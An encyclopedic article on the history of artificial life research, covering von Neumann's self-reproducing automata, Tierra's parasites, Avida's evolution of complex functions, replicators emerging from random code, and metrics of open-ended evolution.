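# Artificial life research and its influence on ideas of open-ended AI agents

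## What artificial life research set out to do

Artificial life researchers study living processes by building systems that exhibit them in software, hardware or chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field and organized its first workshop, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in September 1987. Most of the work has been in software, and its best-known products are digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with errors and so undergo natural selection.

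Every organism that biologists have studied lives on Earth, depends on carbon chemistry and shares a common ancestry with the rest, so biologists cannot tell which features all living things must have and which are accidents of one planet's history. Langton argued in *Artificial Life*, an essay setting out the field's programme, that alien organisms are unlikely to turn up for comparison, so researchers will have to make other examples themselves. He called the wider subject "life-as-it-could-be", with familiar life as one small part of it. The ecologist Thomas Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, described the ideal experiment as watching a set of planetary systems, some identical and some differing in one respect, for billions of years, for which a computer was the practical substitute.

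### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The founding idea of artificial life research is about forty years older than the field's name. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation a machine needs in order to reproduce itself. He was not interested in mere copying, which crystals do in a trivial way. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, he required that the machine also pass on mutations, because he hoped that evolution would lead to complex automata able to solve real problems. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but organisms have produced more complicated organisms. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes him as looking for the threshold of complexity above which machines could also produce more complicated machines.

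Von Neumann's first version of a self-reproducing machine was a thought experiment. A machine floats on a pond among loose machine parts, and it can build any machine for which it has a description. Given a description of itself, it builds a second machine, but the second machine has no description to work from and so cannot reproduce. Von Neumann solved this by adding a separate copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it and attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

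Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, sets the scheme out in symbols. Write φ(X) for the description, or tape, of a machine X. A constructor A reads the tape and builds the machine, so that A + φ(X) → X. A copier B produces a second tape, B + φ(X) → φ(X). A controller C runs the copier, then the constructor, then joins the new machine to the new tape and releases the pair. When X is the whole assembly A + B + C, the assembly reproduces:

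A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

If the tape also describes another machine, D, the offspring and its descendants will have D as well. If an error then alters the part of the tape that describes D, the next machine carries a changed version, D′, while A, B and C stay intact and go on reproducing. Heritable variation can therefore occur without destroying the ability to reproduce. Von Neumann thought the copier was the decisive step because it can duplicate the description of any machine, however complicated.

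Von Neumann came to think that the pond model mixed up the logic of self-reproduction with its materials. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells each take one of a finite number of states. All the cells update at once, using the same table to determine their next state from their own current state and their neighbours'. Von Neumann designed his machine as a pattern in a grid with 29 possible states per cell. He died before finishing, and Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966.

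Langton drew the lesson that a self-reproducing machine must use its description in two ways, as instructions to carry out and as data to copy without interpreting. Biologists found that cells use DNA in both ways. Von Neumann acknowledged that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", namely how real molecules could make up such parts. Langton accepted this omission. He wanted to know how lifelike behaviour arises from the interactions of many simple units, whatever those units are.

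### The Los Alamos workshop

In August 1987 Langton (1987) advertised his workshop on the internet newsgroup sci.bio, offering a $100 prize for the most lifelike piece of software, hardware or "wetware". About 160 people came to the five-day workshop. The sponsors were the laboratory's Center for Nonlinear Studies, Apple, and the Santa Fe Institute, a nearby centre for research on complex systems.

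*Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (Yaeger, 1987), written for colleagues at Apple, lists talks on subjects as varied as self-replicating clays, the chemistry of RNA, simulated ecologies, neural networks and computer-grown flowers. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence within 20 to 50 years, and Eric Drexler spoke on molecular machines.

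According to Langton's report on the meeting, a shared method united these people. In the most lifelike demonstrations, the programmer worked from the bottom up, writing rules for simple individuals and none for the whole. For example, each of Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, or "boids", steers clear of obstacles, avoids bumping into its neighbours and does not stray too far from them. The boids flew as a flock, though nobody had written a rule for flocks. In one run the flock divided to pass a pillar, and a single boid hit it, fluttered for a moment and struggled along behind. Researchers in the field called such results emergent.

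Langton also used the method to distinguish his field from artificial intelligence. He argued that AI researchers did not know how natural intelligence works, so they relied on the one generator of complex behaviour they had, the serial computer program with a central controller. Biologists, he said, understood the mechanisms of life much better, at least in outline, and those mechanisms were parallel and had no controller. AI researchers also aimed at intelligent solutions, while Langton wanted to study ongoing behaviour, whether or not it led to a solution. *The past, present, and future of artificial life*, a 2014 review, similarly contrasts traditional AI systems, in which one complicated controller had access to everything, with artificial life programs, in which many agents acted on local information.

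This is a fair description of the AI of the 1970s and early 1980s, which worked by manipulating symbols, but it fits neural networks badly. Langton treated them as a brief early interest of AI, though several speakers at his own workshop used them. AI itself included both centralised and distributed systems, and Rodney Brooks, head of the robot lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed a six-legged walking robot at the second workshop.

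Langton had a further reason for running systems and watching them. Alan Turing had proved that no machine can determine by inspection, for every possible program, whether the program will ever halt, and later mathematicians extended the result to any non-trivial property of a program's future behaviour. Langton concluded that for some machines "there is no recourse but to run them". Nor does anyone have a general procedure, other than trial and error, for finding a program that produces a wanted behaviour. Because Turing's theorem concerns all possible programs, it does not prevent an engineer from predicting what one carefully built program will do. Langton's conclusion applies more strongly to programs that nobody designed, which evolution produces through trial and error on a large scale.

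### Breeding to a score, and surviving by copying

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of them. These conditions don't depend on chemistry, so a population of programs can meet them. The source of selection distinguishes one kind of digital evolution from another.

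John Holland presented the genetic algorithm at Los Alamos. In this method, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula for scoring candidates. The computer scores every candidate, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the process. The experimenter is breeding the candidates for a chosen trait, as farmers breed cattle for milk.

David Jefferson's simulated ants show both the power and the limits of simulated evolution. Kelly (1990), in *Selected Notes from the Second Artificial Life Conference*, reports that Jefferson, of the University of California, Los Angeles, scored the ants on how far they got through a maze before using up a fixed number of decisions. The best of the initial random ants got two-thirds of the way. After 100 generations, an evolved ant could finish with a perfect score. Jefferson's team then moved the evolved population to a new maze, where it did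 poorly at first and never mastered the maze in the generations they ran. A new population of random ants reached a perfect score sooner. The evolved ants had specialized in the first maze, and any path to a better strategy would have lowered their scores first.

Taylor generalises the point. A population selected by a fixed score moves towards a peak that the experimenter defined in advance and generally stays there, which counts as success in optimisation. The biosphere, by contrast, has kept producing new kinds of organism for more than three billion years, along with new ways of living, such as flight, and new kinds of individual, such as the many-celled body. Evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling down is called open-ended evolution.

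Nobody at the 1987 workshop had an open-ended system. Jefferson also showed a simulation of foxes, rabbits and cabbages, and Yaeger complained that the "programmer-as-god" had to specify every gene, and every effect a gene could have, before the run began. Selection could then rearrange those options but not add new ones. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who bred stick figures called biomorphs on a Macintosh by picking the ones he liked, acknowledged that his program had the same limit. Yaeger noted that speakers said an open-ended system was needed, but no one could suggest how to build one.

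One partial answer was to make the scoring standard change as programs evolved. Danny Hillis evolved programs that sort lists of numbers alongside a second population of test lists, which scored well when the programs failed to sort them. As each population improved, it became harder for the other to score well. According to Taylor, the resulting programs sorted better than those evolved against a fixed set of tests. But the task was still sorting, however good the programs became.

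Langton's report on the first workshop contained a more radical proposal, that the fitness function must itself emerge from the system. Ray explained that in most simulations of evolution, the "organism" is a passive record that the simulator copies or deletes, so someone must specify the criteria for copying in advance. If the organism is instead a program that copies itself, in a computer with limited memory and processing time, no fitness score is necessary. Programs that get themselves copied become common, the rest disappear, and any trick that helps will spread, including tricks the experimenter never thought of. Ray built Tierra on this principle around 1990.

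In such a world, a program's fitness depends on which other programs surround it, and each newcomer changes the conditions for the rest. The population therefore has no fixed fitness peak to reach and stay on, which removes one obstacle to open-endedness. Yaeger's obstacle remains, because a person still chooses the instruction set and how one program can affect another.

### Models of life, or living things

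Ray wrote that he meant to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He would count a system as living if it replicated itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, so a program could qualify. His position is a form of strong artificial life, the view that a suitable program can produce something alive when it runs. Weak artificial life is the view that programs can model living things and help biologists understand them. The terms echo the older distinction between weak and strong AI in philosophy.

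The weak view has few opponents. In *Learning from functionalism* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober compares it to using a computer to work out how a bridge behaves under stress. The computer helps the engineer think, but it is not a bridge. Langton went further in a 1986 paper, quoted in Olson's *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (1997), where he hoped for programs that would "cease to be models of life" because they had come alive.

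Critics questioned on several grounds whether a program could be alive. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, allowed that a synthetic system made of unfamiliar materials might really be alive if it interacted causally with the physical world in the right way. He denied this of virtual systems, which he saw as symbols that people can interpret as if they were alive. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* examines three senses of metabolism and concludes that the one requiring an organism to budget its energy excludes programs, even those that simulate metabolism.

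Olson, a philosopher, asked the more basic question of what exactly is supposed to be alive. He argued that it cannot be a pattern of information, because patterns, unlike living things, do not change. He also ruled out an electrical process inside the machine, because if such processes were organisms, an elephant's metabolism would be a second living thing in addition to the elephant. The remaining candidate is a physical object, some arrangement of metal and silicon in the hardware that comes to life when the program starts and dies when it stops. Olson thought this hypothesis was bold but not absurd.

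If programs copy themselves with errors and compete for memory, natural selection acts on them in the full sense of the term, whether or not they are alive. Experimental results about what such selection produces therefore do not depend on the strong claim that the programs are alive. That claim did affect the field's standing, since it attracted much of the early attention and scorn.

### Growth

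The Santa Fe Institute hosted the second workshop in Santa Fe from 5 to 9 February 1990. Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, put attendance at about 340 scientists, up from 160 at the first workshop, and noted "quite a number of journalists" where there had been few before. Kelly, who also attended, counted only 200 researchers. Yaeger also noticed that many speakers now went straight to their latest results, whereas in 1987 they had explained their disciplines to one another. Langton sought to attract engineers as well, suggesting that software too complex to build by hand might be evolved instead.

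A sister conference followed in Paris that September. In its proceedings, *From Animals to Animats*, Meyer and Wilson describe a meeting of students of animal behaviour with roboticists and AI researchers, on the mechanisms by which animals and perhaps robots adapt. Langton ran a third artificial life workshop in 1992, and the journal *Artificial Life* began publication in 1993. The publisher's synopsis of a book of the journal's early articles describes Langton as both its editor-in-chief and the director of the Santa Fe Institute's Artificial Life Program. The workshop proceedings appeared in the institute's series on the sciences of complexity. Much of the young field therefore depended on the institute and on Langton, who left research before the end of the decade. In books scanned by Google, use of the phrase "artificial life" rose steeply from 1986 and peaked in 1997.

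## Self-replicating programs: Tierra and Avida

The first attempt to make self-copying programs evolve in a shared memory failed. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen adapted the computer game Core War, in which short programs compete for control of a simulated memory, so that its copy command sometimes wrote the wrong instruction. Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that the programs soon started copying code into one another, until no working replicator was left. Ray's Tierra avoided that collapse. The Avida system grew out of work with Tierra and let biologists run controlled experiments.

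### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer with its own machine language. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gave several reasons for not using a real machine's language. Evolving programs might escape and become hard to eradicate, a danger he returned to when he later ran Tierra across a network. Ordinary machine code is also brittle, so almost any random change to a working program breaks it.

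To reduce the brittleness, Ray copied two features of molecular biology. The first was a small instruction set. Instructions in most machine languages include numbers, and each different number in effect makes a different instruction. Ray calculated that the ten basic instructions of the Core War language amounted to about 100 billion by this count. Tierra has 32 instructions and none includes a number, so a program that needs the number four builds it by setting one bit and shifting it left twice.

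The other feature was addressing by template. A jump in ordinary machine code specifies the exact address of its destination. In Tierra, a jump is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The computer searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there, so a jump marked 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray modeled this on proteins, which bind to each other by complementary shape and don't need coordinates.

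The memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Only the organism occupying a block can write to it, and that organism also has exclusive write access to a second block while it builds an offspring there. This protection prevents the overwriting that ruined Rasmussen's system, but any organism can read or run the code in any block.

Processor time in Tierra is analogous to energy. Each organism has its own virtual processor, and a routine called the slicer gives the processors short turns. Ray could make all turns equal, which favors short programs because they have less to copy, or make turns proportional to program length, which makes selection neutral with respect to size.

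When the soup is about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts removing organisms from the top of a queue. New organisms join at the bottom, and an organism generally moves up when one of its instructions causes an error, so old and faulty programs tend to be removed first. The reaper removes an organism's processor and frees its memory but leaves its code in the soup.

Mutation comes from several sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and a bit in a new copy once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly. For example, the one that adds one to a number sometimes adds two or nothing.

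Ray started each run with a single organism, 80 instructions long, which he had written to debug the simulator. This ancestor finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory of that size. It then calls a copying routine, which transfers its code one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the offspring its own processor, and the parent starts again. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 organisms fill the soup and the reaper begins killing organisms to free memory.

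### Parasites, resistant hosts and hyperparasites

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. A single flipped bit can start the best-known lineage. The template 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the first template into the second, the organism finds the false end marker before the real one and calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring receives only those 45 instructions, which do not include the copying routine.

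The 45-instruction offspring can still measure itself and request memory. When it calls the copying routine, the computer finds no matching template in its code and searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an 80-instruction organism is within range, the parasite's processor runs that organism's copying routine. The routine copies whatever block the processor's registers point to. Because these registers hold the parasite's address and length, the host's code copies the parasite and then returns control to it. The host loses no code or processor time, but it now competes for space with a smaller, faster organism.

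A parasite cannot reproduce without a host nearby. When Ray turned off mutation and ran the two types together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce. The parasites' calls to the copying routine then failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

Ray observed evolving soups and ran tests in which he put selected organisms together. Organisms of 79 instructions sometimes took over, and the parasites that kept appearing among them failed to spread. When he placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these organisms, it reproduced a little and soon died out, although it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame this resistance. Ray identified one that could persist alongside the resistant hosts and 14 others of the same length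 that could not.

Other hosts exploited the parasites. One such hyperparasite was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. When a parasite called its copying routine, the routine passed control to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning it to the parasite. The loop reloaded the registers with the hyperparasite's address and length, so from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite.

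Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of closely related programs. Among these, Ray found some 61 instructions long that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on a template at the end of its neighbour to return to its own beginning. Cheats 27 instructions long then appeared between these cooperating programs and took over their processors as control passed from one to the next.

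Ray had written none of these relationships into Tierra. Their names come from his training as an ecologist, and in a later paper he admitted that "what we see is what we know". But anyone can follow the mechanisms instruction by instruction in the code, whatever they are called. The parasites also affected the rest of the community. When Ray put 20 sizes of host in a soup without mutation, only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

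Evolution also made copying more efficient. When selection favoured small size, some organisms shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. Runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped shrinking at different lengths, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions. This is an example of contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier chance events. One lineage evolved a loop that copied three instructions on each pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. It used six cycles per instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's ten.

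In 1992 Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had predefined nothing "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". But that physics and chemistry included many of his own choices, such as the instructions, the search distance, the order of death and the advantage, if any, of being small. Parasites could evolve only because he had let every organism run every other organism's code. Within those rules, evolution determined how programs copied themselves, how long they were and how they exploited one another. Ray did not know which of his choices mattered most, because the first language he designed had worked.

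### What Avida changed

In 1992 Chris Adami began using Tierra to see whether organisms could evolve solutions to specific mathematical problems. For addition, according to Ofria and Wilke, he monitored the numbers going into and out of each organism. If an output was the sum of two inputs, he gave the organism extra processor time, which it could use to copy itself. Organisms did evolve to add, sometimes by methods that baffled Adami, who told *Discover* (2005) that it "seemed completely insane."

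Tierra was awkward for this kind of work, so in 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami in building Avida. Each Avida organism has its own memory as well as its own processor, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot run a neighbour's copying routine. The standard language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them is a valid program, though often not a useful one.

The organisms live on a grid, one to a cell. An offspring goes into its parent's cell or an adjacent one, so a successful type has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. The offspring replaces whatever was in the cell, which keeps the population constant without a reaper.

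Avida kept Adami's use of processor time as a reward. The experimenter chooses certain logic functions in advance, and an organism that performs one of them runs faster. This restores part of the fitness function that Ray had removed, although organisms must still copy themselves and still benefit from copying faster. The resulting ecology is less varied than Tierra's, but researchers can change one condition at a time and trace every ancestor of a successful organism.

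Those advantages attracted Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University who had been running an evolution experiment with 12 populations of bacteria since 1988. Adami sent him the software, and Lenski loaded it on a Friday. By Monday, according to *Discover*, he was tempted to close his laboratory and work only on Avida.

### The evolution of a complex function

Darwin recognised that complicated organs such as the eye were a difficulty for his theory, because they could not appear in one step. He proposed that they evolved through many intermediate forms, which sometimes served other purposes. Biologists have good evidence for this, but the intermediate forms are mostly extinct. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to watch the whole process.

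Their complex feature was a logic function called "equals", which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The language had only one logic instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing "equals" takes at least five *nand* operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

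The main experiment rewarded "equals" and eight simpler functions. Performing a function multiplied an organism's speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of *nand* operations it requires. The easiest functions doubled the speed, while "equals" multiplied it by 32. An organism could earn each reward only once in its life.

Every population started as 3,600 identical organisms, each 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions copied the organism and the other 35 did nothing. Copying changed one instruction in 400 on average, and sometimes added or deleted one. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Later runs omitted some or all of the simpler rewards.

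| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved "equals" |
|---|---:|---:|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| "Equals" and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| "Equals" only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for "equals" failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection preserved nothing that "equals" could build on.

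No single simpler function was essential either. The middle row of the table combines 36 experiments, and in each one the researchers left a different simpler function or pair of functions unrewarded. "Equals" evolved at least once in every experiment. The overall success rate was 34%, compared with 46% when all the functions were rewarded, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Lenski and colleagues also followed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. "Equals" appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The first organism to perform "equals" had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them eliminated the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so the last mutation completed a mechanism whose parts had mostly evolved for other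 uses.

The mutation just before "equals" appeared was one of the harmful ones. It destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the organism that could perform "equals", the ability disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for the next one to work. They found the same dependence in three of the 23 successful populations.

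The researchers expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that "equals" never evolved without them. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a function that needs dozens of parts when the intermediate steps are useful, but it doesn't explain where such steps come from. The researchers supplied them, set larger rewards for harder functions, and ended the list at the ninth. Both Tierra and Avida eventually levelled off.

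### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a human-written replicator. Ray chose this approach because he wanted to study how life diversified, not how it began. Other researchers looked for replicators that would arise without a designer. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to Nils Barricelli, whose replicating structures emerged from populations of simple interacting elements. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search. In 1996 Andrew Pargellis reported replicators that arose from random programs and mutation.

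*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) renewed interest in the question. The team, most of whom worked at Google, filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a modified version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few commands. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Because the instructions could copy or change any byte in the joined pair, a program could rewrite both itself and its partner.

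The simulation had no fitness function and no command that copied a whole program. A program disappeared only when something overwrote it. Even so, self-replicators took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. One of them copied its code backwards, which still produced an exact copy because the code was a palindrome.

To find out where the replicators came from, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs. Replicators had taken over in only three, so they could rarely have been present at the start. Takeovers also occurred about as often with background mutation turned off. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

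Replicators also arose in several other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, probably too long to arise by chance. When they added a replicator to the soup, it often took over quickly, so the difficulty was getting the first one to arise.

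Two years later, part of the same team revised its explanation. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers could detect a replicator only after it had spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a test that could detect the first one. When programs interacted, a replicator appeared after an average of about five million programs had been tested. Generating programs at random took 29 million when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. Making small random changes to existing programs could also be faster than interaction with the right mix of bytes.

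Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators. It beat uniform random search, but searches were faster when they used mixes of bytes that people had chosen with knowledge of the language. Interaction does give replicators a way to spread. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that would have combined copied pieces of code into longer or more complex ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup.

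### Replication together with problem-solving

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined a soup of random programs with tasks like those in Avida. The researchers began with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided them among 32 grids, and gave the programs in each grid a polynomial to evaluate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs had to build multiplication out of simpler operations.

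In each round, the computer gave a program three input numbers and checked its answers. A program that got all three right interacted with another program with a probability of up to 1, compared with 0.3 for a program that failed. The programs interacted in the same way as in the earlier soup. Correct answers therefore gave a program more chances to reproduce, but it still had to contain code that copied it. In Avida, by contrast, the language includes a copy instruction, and correct answers make that instruction run sooner.

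Self-replication and the ability to solve tasks both evolved from random bytes, and each affected the other. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes to do so, which left no room for solving tasks. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators needed only a few bytes because they used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and the number of solved tasks then rose. The shift to compact replicators also occurred without tasks, but more slowly. Compact replicators survived mutations better, and when there were tasks, they also benefited from having free space.

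When the researchers penalized programs for the processor steps they used in the test, most of the evolved programs learned to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, programs behaved differently in the test and in reproduction. The test put the input number in one register, which was therefore nearly always above zero, but during interaction that register always started at zero. Some programs checked the register and stopped early only if it was not zero. Nobody had intended the register's value to signal a test. Avida organisms had earlier evolved to play dead when tested.

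As in Avida, solutions to easy problems helped programs evolve solutions to harder ones. When the grids could not exchange programs, no program solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy polynomials spread to other grids, and programs evolved from them to solve quadratic and cubic ones. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not have the same effect, nor did devoting the entire population to one polynomial at a time. People had supplied the list of tasks, as they had in Avida, but had not put it in order, and useful sequences of tasks emerged through evolution.

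Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the computer did the copying. Programs in this version solved more of the hard polynomials than programs that had to evolve replication, because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and every copy was exact. But the populations that evolved replication had more varied histories. They reached the same polynomial from several different easier ones, while populations with built-in copying usually reached it from the same one.

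## Why digital evolution stopped producing novelty

Tierra's parasites and cheats appeared early in its runs. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a 2016 overview by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports that every run later reached a state in which the only new programs were variants that fared no better or worse than the old ones. Avida is a less clear case, because its organisms' fitness keeps rising slowly, but its early variety also peters out. Evolution on Earth has not settled down in this way, and researchers wanted to know what their programs lacked.

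Artificial life researchers needed a way to recognise open-ended evolution. Novelty alone is too weak a test, since a program that prints random numbers produces something new at every step.

### Counting how long innovations last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, judged innovations by whether they last. Organisms that inherit a useful new gene tend to survive, so the gene stays in the population, while a useless one usually disappears. The method treats an evolving system as a collection of components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or, in the fossil record, families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If Δᵢ(k) is 1 when component i exists at step k and 0 when it does not, the component's activity at time t is

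aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t)

Extinct components drop out of the count. Three statistics summarise the counters:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Cumulative activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of the counters of all components present. Dividing it by D(t) gives the mean activity.
- New activity, N(t) = (1/D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), uses only the components whose counters lie between two values, a₀ and a₁. This window picks out components that have lasted just long enough to suggest that they are useful.

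A component can also last through luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation, a population in which chance alone decided which genotypes survived. Each birth in the real run triggered the reproduction of a randomly chosen member of the shadow, with the same mutation rate, and each death triggered the death of a randomly chosen member. The researchers subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's and attributed the remainder to selection. They also used the shadow to place the window, centring it on the level of activity that was equally likely in both runs.

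Suppose a small world holds four genotypes at step 100, which have existed for 100, 40, 15 and 5 steps. Diversity is 4, cumulative activity is 160 and mean activity is 40. If the window runs from 30 to 50, only the second genotype counts as new, so new activity is 40/4 = 10. If mean activity in the shadow is 12, selection accounts for the other 28. Now suppose the same four genotypes are the only ones present at step 200. Their counters are now 200, 140, 115 and 105, so mean activity has risen to 140 although nothing has evolved, and new activity has fallen to zero. A rising mean is evidence of continuing innovation only if new activity also stays positive.

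Bedau and colleagues sorted long runs into three classes, after subtracting the shadow's activity where there was one:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interaction |
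| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is a simulated world created by John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with, and they reproduce once they have collected enough resources to copy their strings. Echo held one genotype at a time when there was almost no mutation. When mutation was almost constant, offspring hardly ever resembled their parents, so selection had nothing to preserve. At mutation rates between these extremes, useful genotypes appeared and lasted, but diversity always levelled off.

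The researchers used two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other covering 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity rose from the Cambrian period onwards despite mass extinctions. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers and a colleague, had found a similar contrast between fossils and two artificial systems. One of them, Evita, closely resembled Tierra.

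The comparison is uneven. Bedau and colleagues had no shadow for the fossils and assumed that any family successful enough to leave a trace must have been well adapted. They acknowledged that recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. They also compared a planet with Echo worlds that had only a single site.

Their definition of "unbounded" is also demanding. A quantity is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. No finite run can establish that, and a quantity that grew forever but ever more slowly, like a logarithm, would count as bounded. In practice, researchers mostly looked at whether the curve seemed to flatten.

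### Longer programs, but not more complex ones

Activity statistics do not measure complexity, and many people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms directly. His measure is roughly the amount of a program that cannot change without altering what the program does. Tierra has 32 instructions, so if ω different programs of length ℓ all behave identically, the complexity of each, counted in instructions, is

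C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

If 20 of an organism's 80 instructions could be anything at all, then ω is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60.

Standish determined which programs behaved identically by pitting organisms from a long run against one another in pairs and grouping those that had the same effects, which gave him 26 types. He then estimated how many equivalents each type had by mutating it and sampling the results, which took nearly eight years of processor time.

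The run lasted six billion instructions, under the setting that gives longer programs proportionally more processor time. Organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but they did not become more complex. One 80-instruction type from the start of the run had a complexity of about 70, while a 397-instruction type that appeared more than halfway through had a complexity of about 34. Most of the longer type's code made no difference to how it interacted with other organisms. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that complexity might need more time to build up in the unused code.

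### Geb passes the test

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system had reached class 3, and they considered building one that did to be among the field's highest priorities. In 2006, Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reported that his system Geb had reached class 3.

Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most one agent in each. An agent's genes are rules for growing a neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agent can try to mate with or kill whatever is in front of it, turn left or right, or move forward. There is no fitness function, so agents survive and reproduce only through what they and their neighbours do. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while fighting and mating. Other agents then evolved to turn towards the circling ones and attack them.

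Channon's components were the genes that helped to build a network. Geb allowed at most 20 neurons per agent and 400 agents, which bounded the diversity of components, so it could pass only if mean activity grew without limit. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never observed it. In a typical Geb run, with six million time steps and more than 580 million births, mean activity kept rising far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. Three of the 20 runs failed, two because the population almost died out and one because the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

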